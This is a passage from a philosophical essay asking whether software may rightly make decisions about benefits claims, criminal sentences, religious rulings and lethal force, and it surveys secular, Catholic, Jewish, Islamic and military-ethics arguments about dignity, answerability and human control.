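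Vallor and Vierkant anticipate this. They say that even if something else could motivate people to follow moral norms, moral address between people who are vulnerable to one another would still be valuable, because it helps form our sense of who we are and sustains trust and solidarity. This part of their view bears most directly on the matched case, but they give it only a few lines. It is also mainly a claim about what society would lose if moral address became rare, which does not yet show that one correct refusal wrongs the woman who receives it.

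### Letting the agency answer for its software

The agency could reply that it will answer for the software's decision by appointing an official who can meet the woman and has the power to reverse the refusal. Vallor and Vierkant's own examples support the view that a person can answer for a decision a machine made. They imagine a medic who invented and built a diagnostic system and is the only person deploying it. He may have no idea why it got a diagnosis wrong, but he is obviously the person who must answer to the patient.

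*Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes a more general case for treating the problem as an institutional one. It argues that the "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody is responsible for what an AI system does, reduces either to the problem of many hands, in which many people each contribute a little to a result, or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. Vallor and Vierkant agree that bureaucracies and corporations have long had similar gaps and that the solutions will probably be similar. But they expect automation to make the problem worse by splitting what used to be one person's act into pieces that nobody intends as a whole.

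The appointed official can explain why the agency uses the software, listen to the woman and correct a mistake. He can't give her his reasons for refusing her claim, because the software made that decision. If he reads the file and decides again, he can answer for the new decision, but then a human has made it.

This is probably good enough for a disability claim. The woman can address someone with the authority to act, even if he becomes involved late. Answerability therefore gives her a strong claim to contest the machine's decision before a human, the form of the right that the argument from recognition respect fitted rather badly. It offers much less support for banning machines from making the first decision. By the same standard, an agency is wrong to make front-desk officials face angry claimants while giving them no power over the result.

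### Why criminal sentencing is the hardest case

In a benefits case, it is mostly the claimant who makes a moral demand of the agency, since the agency isn't accusing her of anything. A criminal court also makes a moral demand of the defendant. According to Duff, who developed his theory in *Trials and Punishments* (1986) and *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001), this is much of the point of a trial.

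Duff thinks a trial calls a defendant to answer a charge of wrongdoing, as one citizen among others. One piece of evidence is that courts don't try people who are unfit to plead. If a trial were only meant to find out who did what, a court could convict a defendant who understood nothing of the proceedings, if the evidence was good enough. Duff thinks courts don't do this because such a defendant can't answer the charge. When a court convicts an offender, it tells him that what he did was wrong, and the punishment continues that message. Duff compares punishment to a secular penance, which should bring the offender to face what he has done and repent, and give him a way to apologise to those he wronged. He may refuse to listen, but the court must still address him as someone who could be persuaded.

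Strawson similarly thought that when we blame an offender, we withdraw some of our goodwill because we continue to see the offender as a member of the moral community. He admitted that punishment has its uses, but thought that describing it only as a way to control behaviour leaves out "something vital", because that is how we would talk about people towards whom we took the objective attitude.

Suppose software gives a burglar the same three-year prison sentence that experienced judges would have given. If the purpose of prison is to deter burglars or keep them off the streets, he has lost nothing. On Duff's theory, his fellow citizens should have told him that they condemn what he did, and no one has. In the benefits office, an official might make up for this later, but that is harder here because part of the sentence's purpose was to condemn the burglar. A judge who reads out the software's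 figure without having formed any view of the crime is in much the same position as the airline desk agent.

A critic could say that the legislature has already condemned burglary in a statute, and that the software only passes the message on. Mandatory sentences work a bit like this. An English judge must give a convicted murderer a life sentence, whatever the judge thinks of it. But people have still heard the murderer's defence and found him guilty, so he has had to answer to someone. Duff's theory may therefore allow a machine to calculate the length of a sentence, as long as humans hold the trial and mean the condemnation. The theory also barely applies to an automatic parking fine, which hardly anyone takes as a moral message.

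Real courts often fall far short of Duff's ideal. Most American convictions follow a guilty plea, and the hearing may be brief. Duff offers his theory partly as a standard for criticising such courts, so their failings don't refute it. But they weaken the case for keeping software out of those courts, since a defendant who would have had only a few minutes with a distracted judge loses little conversation if software decides instead.

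### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that judgement should be role-reversible, meaning that the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. A juror in a theft trial might one day be the defendant in another. Knowing this gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of god", and it makes the verdict a kind of self-rule, because people who live under the law are applying it to each other. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this explains some of the main features of jury trials, though not why juries first arose. They conclude that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

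They mean this to hold even if machines become better than people by every utilitarian measure. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, a later paper by Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), links role-reversibility to mercy, drawing on Aristotle and Seneca among others. It argues that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is both central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle.

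Software in the matched case would be lenient wherever experienced judges were, so the burglar would get the shorter sentence from either. But with the software, no person who could justly have punished him more would have decided to hold back. He might reasonably care about that, but it's less clear that the law owes him such a decision, since people usually think of mercy as something an offender can't demand.

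Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is valuable for the ends it serves, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, it makes sense to keep human judges under the law because they might otherwise become careless or cruel, but a machine with no interests of its own may not need that restraint. And if sentencing software can also sentence the legislators who approve it, a country keeps at least some of the self-rule that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want.

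Role-reversibility would also rule out too much if we took it literally. A citizen who works as an immigration judge can't be deported, and an adult judge can no longer be a defendant in a youth court. Requiring only that these judges can imagine themselves in the other person's place would replace actual exposure to the law with sympathy, which some judges lack. The idea fits the benefits office better, because an assessor could injure his own spine and need the same benefit.

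### The silence of juries

Juries are a problem for the view that answering to someone means giving them reasons. In England and the United States, a criminal jury normally announces its verdict without giving reasons. The defendant has no right to question the jurors, and English law generally makes it an offence for jurors to reveal what they said in the jury room. Yet many people regard the jury as the fairest part of the criminal process.

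Before the verdict, the defendant put his case to twelve jurors who could understand it and be moved by it. The judge can explain the sentence, and a higher court can hear an appeal. A defender of answerability can point to all of this, but by Vallor and Vierkant's standard the jurors are barely answerable, because they go home afterward and will probably never have to face the defendant, even if they were wrong.

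If a fair decision required every decision-maker to be answerable afterwards, jury verdicts would be objectionable, which few people believe. I think a defender of the dignity argument should drop that requirement and say that what matters most is a hearing before someone who can understand a moral plea, with an institution that can answer for the decision later. But the argument then depends on whether a machine could understand such a plea.

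### Could a future AI be a moral agent?

Vallor and Vierkant say that a responsible agent needs at least moral awareness, reflection, understanding, motivation, deliberation and judgement, and that no existing machine qualifies. They reject the philosopher Gogoshin's view that behaving reliably according to moral norms is enough. They argue that holding people responsible is meant to develop their own grasp of moral reasons, and that we don't consider an asteroid responsible just because we could steer it away from the Earth. But a system would be much harder to dismiss than an asteroid if it noticed when a norm applied to a new situation, could explain why, and changed its conduct when someone showed that it had acted wrongly.

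The kind of responsibility also matters. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that writers use the word "responsibility" in different senses. Some are mainly concerned with whether an AI system can deserve punishment, while another means answerability, an obligation to explain and justify conduct. A future system might be responsible in one of these senses and not the other. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* mentions a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that AI systems could bear responsibility as organisations do. We hold companies to account even though they have no feelings of their own. But a company has employees and directors who can feel ashamed of what it did, and a program has no such people inside it.

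Strawson's remarks about children suggest the change could be gradual. Parents treat a child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to reason with, and the balance shifts as the child grows up. If AI systems developed similarly, there might be a long period when nobody could be sure whether a claimant was reasoning with a system or only pretending to.

Even if a future AI did understand moral demands, Susienka would say it still lacked the obligations people have to one another. Darwall's account helps explain why this might matter, since the woman needs a listener who not only understands her but whom she has the authority to demand an answer from. A stranger on a bus might understand her case perfectly without owing her an answer. The official owes her one because he acts for a state they both belong to. Duff likewise thinks that a court must have the standing to call a defendant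 to account, and that a state may have lost that standing if it has treated the defendant as an outsider.

However, people can create relationships like these. For example, someone who became a citizen last month can serve on a jury. A legislature could give an AI the official's job, require it to answer claimants' complaints, and dismiss it if it did this badly. Whether that would make the AI answerable, rather than just replaceable, seems to depend on whether it could care about having wronged someone.

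Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's test is more demanding, because a robot judge would also have to be a possible defendant. AI systems would need interests that a sentence could harm, and the law would have to give them duties and settle whom to punish when a thousand copies of the same system were running. A country where all this had happened would have largely accepted AI systems as members. Anyone there who still objected to a robot judge would have to argue, on grounds other than answerability, that only human beings can belong to the community whose members answer to each other.

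## What do the Catholic Church and other religious traditions teach?

Several religious bodies have offered such grounds. The Catholic Church's teaching is the most detailed and rests on the belief that God created people in his image. Under its strictest rules, which fully reserve decisions for humans, no machine may decide to kill and doctors may not hand treatment decisions to AI. For jobs, credit and public services, which are closer to the woman's disability claim, the Church mostly asks that someone be responsible and that people be able to appeal. American evangelicals and a Conservative rabbi have taken similar views of responsibility. Jewish and Islamic law also contain much older rules about who may give a religious ruling, but these apply only within a religious community.

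### Choosing and deciding

Pope Francis (2024), in *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, told the leaders of seven rich democracies that machines can choose but only humans can decide. A machine picks one of several options using fixed criteria or statistics. People can also decide "in their hearts", which takes the practical wisdom that Greek philosophers called phronesis. He concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", even when a matter is urgent. (Francis read only part of the speech aloud, as The Tablet reported, but the full text went into the official record.)

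Moor would have disagreed with Francis, because he held that some machines do decide. If machines can't decide anything, nobody could break Francis's rule against letting them decide. Francis presumably meant that people shouldn't let a machine's choice take effect where a situation calls for a decision. He mentioned governing as an example, but gave no test for recognising such situations.

Francis's reason also fits some cases better than others. He warned of a future without hope if people lost the ability "to make decisions about themselves and their lives". A patient who must accept whatever treatment a program selects has lost that ability. The woman in the benefits office never had the power to decide her own claim, so she does not lose it when software decides instead. Francis then made a milder request, for "a space for proper human control" over the choices AI programs make. An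 agency could provide that by letting officials overrule its software.

Seven months later, two Vatican departments went into more detail in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Francis approved. It says that only a human being is "truly a moral agent", who decides freely and accepts the consequences. Humans must therefore keep ultimate responsibility for decisions they make with AI, and those who follow a machine's results are responsible "for the power they have delegated". This wording assumes that people will sometimes delegate, but the note also says that decisions about patients' treatment "should never be delegated to AI".

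The Vatican's rule that humans must make treatment decisions has no exception for systems that are more accurate than doctors. The Vatican bases it on medical staff's responsibility for their patients, whose dignity they must respect and whose informed consent they need. It also fears that replacing staff with machines would worsen the loneliness of illness. But the rule is hard to apply literally. Some people with diabetes wear a pump whose algorithm adjusts their insulin every few minutes, and it would be absurd to have a doctor approve each dose. The rule is more plausible if it is limited to choices such as whether to operate or stop treatment. A doctor and patient could then choose the pump together and let it set the doses.

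### Lethal "or otherwise irreversible" decisions

Francis's successor, Pope Leo XIV (2026), returned to the subject in *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026. It is an encyclical, a papal letter that carries more authority than a speech or a departmental note. Leo wrote that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He was replying to people who talk of "artificial moral agents", as if machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than humans. He argued that moral judgement is more than calculation because it involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person". A machine that matched or beat human judges would still lack these, so his rule would still apply to it.

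It isn't clear which decisions "otherwise irreversible" covers. The sentence comes under the heading "Weapons and artificial intelligence", and in the next paragraph Leo mentions "irreversible decisions made in the context of war". He may have meant the phrase to add only military decisions that don't kill anyone directly, such as an attack on a city's water supply. In the rest of the passage, which is about war, Leo asks armies to be able to identify who is responsible for a strike, not to let speed displace moral judgement, and to protect civilians. He also says that people must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, and that the use of lethal force must remain under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

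But Leo's reason also applies outside war. A surgeon deciding whether to amputate a leg needs a conscience, and needs to recognise the patient as a person, as much as an officer choosing a target does. Applying the rule more broadly would also fit with *Antiqua et Nova*, which bans delegating treatment decisions and which Leo lists among the existing authoritative contributions. The rule would then plausibly cover withdrawing life support, placing a child for adoption against the parents' wishes, and deporting a refugee to a country that may kill her. Although the heading supports the military interpretation, the broader one seems better because it fits Leo's argument and because it would be odd to hold that software may order an amputation but not an air strike.

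Leo's rule needs a limit, because nobody can undo lost time. A court can release a wrongly imprisoned man but can't give him back the year he served. If an agency refuses to pay a woman what it owes her and reverses that decision six months later, she may have lost her home by then. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, so anyone applying the rule would have to judge how much of the harm a later decision could repair.

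### Jobs, credit and public services

In an earlier chapter, Leo discusses civil decisions and warns that institutions may hand decisions about employment, credit, public services and even people's reputations entirely to automated systems that have no concept of mercy. He usually qualifies his objections, which makes them narrower than a ban. He criticises giving an algorithm the power to select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment", and systems that exclude people "without the possibility of appeal".

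His remedy is to define responsibility at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it. Someone must be able to account for and justify a decision, and others must be able to challenge it and have any harm put right. In a later chapter, he asks for decisions about credit, hiring and services to be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

In these paragraphs, Leo condemns unaccountable delegation but doesn't clearly forbid delegation itself. In the matched case, the agency explains its refusals, hears appeals and accepts liability for mistakes, so it already does most of what he asks.

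This is puzzling, because Leo also says that AI systems have no moral conscience, since they "do not judge good and evil" or bear responsibility for consequences. Deciding who deserves a job or public help looks like a moral judgement. If moral judgement takes a conscience, why may software make such a decision at all? One possible answer is that a person can still step in when a decision is reversible. If the software refuses the woman's claim and she appeals, an official can judge her case by conscience, but nobody can do this for someone the machine has already killed. Leo's rules for war and for civil life would then both serve to let a person judge the decision by conscience while it can still be changed.

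This would explain why appeals matter so much to him. It would also make his civil rules more demanding than they look, because some people with a strong case are too ill or discouraged to appeal. No human will ever consider their cases in conscience unless officials seek them out.

### The argument from mercy

Leo's complaint that automated systems don't know mercy comes from *Audience with participants in the “Minerva Dialogues” meeting*, a speech that Pope Francis (2023) gave to scientists, engineers and business leaders. Francis urged them to be cautious about delegating judgements to algorithms that process data on someone's past. He said that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change". *Antiqua et Nova* repeats the passage in its criticism of social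 scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour or characteristics.

At the G7, Francis gave the example of a judge deciding whether a prisoner may serve the rest of a sentence at home. A program predicts whether the prisoner will reoffend, using facts such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and perhaps also ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years earlier might count against him. Yet people can surprise us, and Francis thought a machine could not take this into account. His argument is roughly this:

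1. People can change in ways that their past does not predict.
2. Whoever decides a person's future should leave room for such change.
3. A machine that judges from past data cannot leave room for it.
4. So people should not leave these decisions to machines.

If the third premise is about prediction, it is false. When a program puts a prisoner's chance of reoffending at 30 per cent, that already means he will probably not reoffend, and the program can lower the figure when he finishes an apprenticeship. Lawmakers can also write second chances into the rules. Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, many convictions become "spent" after a time, and for most jobs an employer may no longer hold them against an applicant. Software can ignore a spent conviction completely, which a suspicious employer may be unable to do.

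Leo's version of the argument depends less on prediction. He accepts that machines can simulate empathy, but he wants mercy and forgiveness to be "real political actions" rather than appearances. As with mercy in sentencing, prisoners in the matched case would lose no leniency, but they would lose someone who chose to trust them. Unlike mercy, which mainly concerns what a person has done, hope concerns what that person may become. Leo writes that an error is a flaw to correct for an algorithm but can be "a catalyst for profound change" for a person.

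Hope may also help bring about the change. A judge who releases a prisoner she has doubts about can tell him she is taking a chance on him, and he may behave better because he doesn't want to let her down. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. A prisoner is less likely to feel he owes anything to a risk score. If such trust works, fewer of the judge's prisoners will reoffend, which researchers could check. Her better results would then be reason enough to prefer her to the machine, without the dignity argument. If it doesn't work, a prisoner can't demand that anyone hope for him, just as he can't demand mercy.

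The argument applies to fewer decisions than Leo's list suggests. Parole, pardons and debt relief leave room for mercy. A benefits official who must refuse a claim under the criteria has no discretion to show mercy, and paying the claimant out of pity would be unfair to others refused under the same rule. She would gain more if the legislators who write the criteria were compassionate, and Leo's word "political" seems to allow for that.

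### Responsibility before God

In 2019 the ERLC, the ethics and public-policy body of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI with more than 60 signatories. The signatories welcome AI as an aid to moral decision-making and grant that it often processes data better than humans can. But they deny that people "can or should cede" their moral accountability to "any form of AI that will ever be created" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2019). Their reason is that God will judge only humanity, both for its own actions and for those of the tools it makes.

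This is a claim about responsibility, and it doesn't by itself reserve any decision for humans. If nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, the director who installs the benefits software remains responsible for every refusal, but may accept that and still let the software decide. Parents may hire a babysitter even though they remain responsible for their child. To rule out delegation, the signatories would have to add that people can meet some responsibilities only by deciding in person. They come closest in their article on war, where they deny that people can delegate "human agency or moral culpability" to AI.

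Another of their articles could support a broader limit. In it, the signatories deny that anyone should use technology "to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone (Christianity Today, 2019). A government run entirely by machines might do this, but it's hard to see how an agency's software would while officials still control it.

Nevins (2019) considered similar questions in *AI, Autonomous Machines & Halakhah*, a responsum, or rabbi's formal answer to a question of Jewish law (halakhah). The law committee of Conservative Judaism, one of the religion's main American movements, approved it that June. In a short summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, Nevins writes that machines may help people make and carry out momentous decisions, but that a human must remain responsible, especially in matters of life and death.

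Jewish law has long considered who is responsible when one person sends another to do wrong. According to the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, the sender is usually not liable, because the agent should have refused. One of its rabbis limits this rule to agents who are subject to the law. A machine is not, so on his view the person who sent it would not be exempt.

The Rome Summit on AI Ethics' *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (2025), signed by Jewish and Christian leaders, calls for AI to remain "under responsible human control". An agency could satisfy this without reserving any decisions for humans.

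### Who may give a religious ruling?

An observant Jew who asks a chatbot whether she may take a certain medicine on the Sabbath may wonder whether even a correct answer counts as a ruling. *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, from the Israeli rabbinical organisation Tzohar, describes one view, that halakhah has an "institutional" side and that only a skilled rabbi can rule. The rabbi may use AI to find sources and compare opinions, but the machine's own rulings would have no force. Catholics have a comparable rule that only a priest can absolve sins in confession, however wise a program's advice might be.

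Some writers find it hard to say what disqualifies a machine from being a posek, an authority who decides questions of Jewish law. Jewish Vues' *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* considers several possible reasons. One is that rabbis may receive divine help with their rulings, but if the help is for the questioner's sake, God could surely give it through software. Another is that if a learned non-Jew who can think and reason may not rule, a machine certainly may not, but the writer knows of no text that excludes non-Jews. Gil Student, quoted in Mosaic's *Can Artificial Intelligence Render Decisions of Jewish Law?* (2023), cites the thirteenth-century French rabbi Isaac of Corbeil, who held that anyone capable of ruling has a religious duty to do so if nobody more capable is available. A machine can't have religious duties, though that alone doesn't prove that its rulings are invalid.

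The principle that bears most directly on the matched case is "it is not in heaven", which a questioner raises in *Halakhic Ruling by AI*, an online exchange. It comes from a Talmudic story about rabbis who disagree over whether an oven is ritually pure. The others outvote Rabbi Eliezer, but he appeals to heaven, and a heavenly voice confirms that he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the law is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. The questioner concludes that God gave the law to human beings, whose sincere judgement prevails even when it is wrong.

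Few stories show more clearly people preferring a human ruling to a more accurate one. But this story is about who may interpret a law that a community believes God gave it, so it doesn't imply that software wrongs a Jewish patient by reading her scan. And a rabbi who thinks that to rule on the law is simply to find the correct answer has less reason to exclude a machine that finds it reliably.

In Islamic law, a judge's ruling binds the parties, while a fatwa is a scholar's opinion, and the person who asked for it is normally free to consult someone else. Scholars traditionally expect anyone who issues fatwas to have learning and good character, so a chatbot's answer might not count as a fatwa, but following it would at least be optional. Judges must meet stricter requirements. The eleventh-century jurist al-Mawardi wanted a judge to be, among other things, a Muslim adult of sound mind and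 upright character who knew the law. Software could meet only the last condition. A saying attributed to Muhammad also condemns judges who rule in ignorance, along with those who knowingly rule unjustly, which suggests that a correct verdict isn't enough.

Al-Mawardi's list of qualifications for judges also required them to be free men, but several Muslim-majority countries now appoint women, so such lists can change. Jurists wrote them to choose among human candidates, so they are only indirect evidence of how Islamic law should treat machines.

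All these rules reserve a religious office for qualified members of a community. A believer can accept them and still let a bank's software decide on her loan. The Catholic Church's claims are much wider, because it tells governments, hospitals and armies, Catholic or not, what they must leave to humans.

### Do these views depend on theology?

Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to care that only humans will face his judgement. Many political philosophers, following John Rawls, think the state should justify its basic laws with reasons that citizens of any faith or none could accept. If the case for reserving decisions for humans depended on theology, it would not meet that standard.

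Francis partly anticipated this objection. He told the G7 that people who rank values differently can still find shared principles, and pointed to the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 declaration meant to appeal to other religions, international organisations and companies. The Vatican similarly describes human rights as a "point of convergence". Such agreement has a good precedent in the discussions around the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part, recalled that people with opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights on condition that no one asked them why. But this works only while people agree on what a principle requires. Two people who both believe in dignity may disagree about whether software can refuse a disability claim, and they will then have to discuss their reasons for believing in it.

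Restating the religious reasons in secular terms is more promising. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks religious ideas can contribute to lawmaking if people translate them into terms that others can accept. His example is the belief that God made humans in his image, which became the idea that everyone has equal dignity. Leo's reason for his rule on irreversible decisions translates easily, because conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other person are close to what Susienka thinks a decision-maker owes the woman in the benefits office. Her argument, whether or not it succeeds, doesn't depend on God. Hope translates well too, since a parole board doesn't have to believe in grace to believe that prisoners can reform.

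The claim that machines will never qualify is harder to put in secular terms. The evangelical signatories rule out any AI, present or future, and the Vatican holds that even an AI that appeared truly intelligent would "remain functional in nature". A secular defender, like Susienka, has to point to something machines lack, and future machines might have it. Leo writes that AI systems don't understand what they produce, just after saying that much about their inner workings is still unknown and that statements about AI soon go out of date. New evidence could overturn his denial if he bases it on current systems, and many people will not accept it if he bases it on a doctrine of the soul.

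The Vatican says that a person's worth doesn't depend on abilities, yet it excludes machines from certain decisions partly because they lack abilities. These positions are compatible because having dignity is different from being fit to decide. An unconscious patient has full dignity but can't judge a case. By the same reasoning, a machine that was fit to judge might have no dignity of its own.

Legislators could adopt all of Leo's rules without claiming that machines will never qualify to make these decisions. They could base the rules on what present machines lack and reconsider them if that changed. The evangelical signatories could support the same law, but they would have to oppose repealing it however much machines improved.

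## Is it worse to be killed on a machine's decision?

Philosophers have examined the dignity argument more thoroughly for weapons than for any civilian decision. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Suppose a soldier is crossing a field to rejoin his unit when an autonomous drone recognises his uniform and rifle and kills him. The laws of war allow armies to attack enemy soldiers, and an experienced pilot would have fired on the same images, so the drone did not make a mistake. Did the killing still wrong him in a way that it would not have if the pilot had fired?

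### The duty to judge before killing

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the laws of war assume humans will apply them. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Asaro thinks these rules require someone to exercise judgement, as a court does when it applies a statute, and not merely to reach the right result. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered whether to take that life, so nobody may give a machine the authority to kill.

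The comparison with a court is weak for soldiers. A court judges what a defendant did, whereas the laws of war mostly let armies kill enemy soldiers because they are soldiers. An air force may bomb a barracks full of sleeping conscripts without considering any of them individually. So the drone did not deny the soldier in the field a hearing he had a right to. Asaro's argument fits policing much better, because police officers may normally kill only to stop a serious threat to life, and they have to judge whether the particular person poses one.

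In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, a South African human-rights lawyer who was then the United Nations' investigator of unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. He thought it might be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death. In later papers, including *Autonomous Weapons Systems: Living a Dignified Life and Dying a Dignified Death* (2016), he argued that such weapons reduce their targets to data and leave them no one whose humanity they could appeal to.

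The complaint about data has the same problem as the German object formula. A pilot who fires at a shape on a screen also treats the soldier as something to destroy, so Heyns needs to explain why it is worse for a machine to make the decision.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offer an explanation in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They begin by arguing that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a robot cannot replicate it. This would matter little in the matched case, where the drone and the pilot agree. But they also argue that a robot's decisions would be deficient even if they were the same as a good soldier's, or better:

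1. A killing is morally worse in one respect if whoever carries it out does not act for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a killing by an autonomous weapon is worse in that respect, even when a good soldier would have killed the same person.

To support the first premise, they imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He follows the laws of war scrupulously and kills only people a decent soldier would also have killed. Most of us would still think a commander had some reason to send the decent soldier instead.

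The example is persuasive, but the racist acts for a bad reason, while the drone has no reason. A soldier who feels nothing and follows the rules is a closer comparison. It's less obvious that a commander should hesitate to send him, especially if he makes fewer mistakes. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this, since they claim only that the killing is worse in one respect, which better results might outweigh.

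A critic could also say that the reasons that matter are those of the officer who launched the drone. A bullet has no reasons either, and nobody thinks that makes a killing worse. The dignity argument therefore works only if the drone's choice of target replaces the officer's. The officer had reasons for attacking enemy soldiers in that area, but perhaps none for attacking this particular man.

### Respect between enemies

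Robert Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) starts from an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person to whom we could justify what we are doing. Sparrow thinks we can treat an enemy this way only if somebody decides to kill him. An army that releases autonomous weapons may kill a man without anyone having decided anything about him, much as a farmer who sets traps kills rats.

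Sparrow also admits that respect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no pain, and cultures disagree about what insults the dead, but it's wrong to treat a body in a way that everyone around understands as contempt. He suggests that widespread revulsion at killing by machine may help make it disrespectful in the same way. This is plausible, but people could become used to such weapons, as they became used to submarines. Using them would then express less contempt, and a ban based on convention would lose some of its support.

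Jenkins and Purves replied that Sparrow had not found a real difference between autonomous weapons and those that armies already use. They added that sending robots might be more respectful than sending soldiers if the robots would kill fewer civilians.

### Shells, mines and frightened soldiers

Two other critics focus on dignity itself. Dieter Birnbacher, in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), argues that it makes no difference to people under attack whether the weapon has a pilot, and that whatever violates their dignity in an autonomous attack is also present in a conventional bombing. Amanda Sharkey, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), accepts that these weapons offend against dignity in several senses. But she finds that other weapons do too, and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on dignity alone.

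The comparison with human soldiers is the easiest for a defender of the dignity argument to answer. A frightened nineteen-year-old who fires at a moving shape doesn't deliberate about his victim, but he could. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, held his fire when a half-dressed man ran along a trench holding up his trousers, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". The same reply applies to the inattentive benefits assessor, and it has the same limit here, since in most battles there is little chance that a soldier will recognize his target in this way.

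Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument. Gunners fire at map coordinates several miles away and rarely learn who was there. If it is wrong to kill someone without considering him individually, armies have been wronging soldiers this way for over a century. Sparrow answers that even with a long-range missile, a person has decided to kill whoever is at the target. That is true of an officer who orders a barrage on a trench, and almost as true of one who sends a drone to attack any enemy soldier in one field during the next ten minutes. But an officer who releases a thousand drones over a province for a month knows far less about who will die and why.

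Sparrow's reply therefore succeeds as an objection to the month-long release but not to the ten-minute attack. The important factor is how much a human knew and decided about the people who died, and this varies more among autonomous weapons than between a short-range drone and a shell.

Mines need no operator once laid, and most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. The treaty is weak evidence that people already accept the dignity argument, because the main complaint about mines was that they maimed farmers and children, often years after a war had ended. A mine that reliably recognised soldiers and disarmed itself at the ceasefire would not raise that complaint. A defender of the dignity argument can still call such a mine disrespectful, and armies would lose little by giving it up, since few depend on mines as they depend on artillery.

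So Sharkey is right that dignity does not set autonomous weapons apart from all other weapons. This doesn't refute the argument, because killing with other weapons can be wrong for the same reason. But anyone who uses it against every autonomous weapon also has to condemn much of ordinary warfare.

### A weapon that spares civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks autonomous weapons could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait to be sure before firing. It also feels no anger or panic. He cites a survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect.

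Arkin also worries that people under stress see what they expect to see. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The warship's crew believed the aircraft was a fighter diving towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

Suppose Arkin is right, and autonomous drones would kill half as many civilians as soldiers do. If dignity always came first, an army would still have to use soldiers, and twice as many civilians would die so that a human could make each decision. Heyns came close to accepting this when he wrote that if machine killing is inherently wrong, no other consideration could justify it. That position is very hard to defend to the families of the additional civilians killed, who also had dignity. It is much more reasonable to treat the wrong of machine killing as one consideration among several, as Purves, Jenkins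 and Strawser do.

An army might not have to choose between dignity and civilian lives, though. Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks an attack if it would break the rules. The dignity argument is compatible with a machine that only holds fire. An army could therefore require a human to decide on every attack and let the machine veto it, which would keep much of the protection Arkin wants. This would not work where an enemy jams the radio link or an incoming missile leaves only seconds to respond. But shooting down a missile normally kills nobody, so the dignity argument barely applies to that case. The choice becomes unavoidable mainly when an army wants to hunt people where its officers can't see them.

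### Does the victim have to know?

The soldier in the field probably never saw the drone. Even if he had, he couldn't have told whether a pilot was controlling it.

Heyns's point about appealing to an enemy's humanity faces a serious problem. Someone facing a rifleman can raise his hands or plead, but a person in the path of a missile can't, whether a person or a machine fired it. Soldiers have also surrendered to drones by signalling to the camera, and software could learn to recognise the signal. A victim's hope depends on what he believes, so if the wrong lay in his despair, an army could prevent it by making him believe that a person controlled the drone, even if no one did.

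Nobody would think that this deception solved the problem, which suggests that the better versions of the argument don't depend on what the victim knows. People can be wronged without ever finding out, as when a friend betrays a confidence. If the soldier was entitled to have a person consider whether to kill him, the army violated that right whether or not he found out. Sparrow's version does require some people to understand what the attack expresses, but they could be the soldier's family or the public on either side.

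### Where the UN talks stand

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the convention's group of experts adopted a set of elements for a future agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the group's definition, which covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

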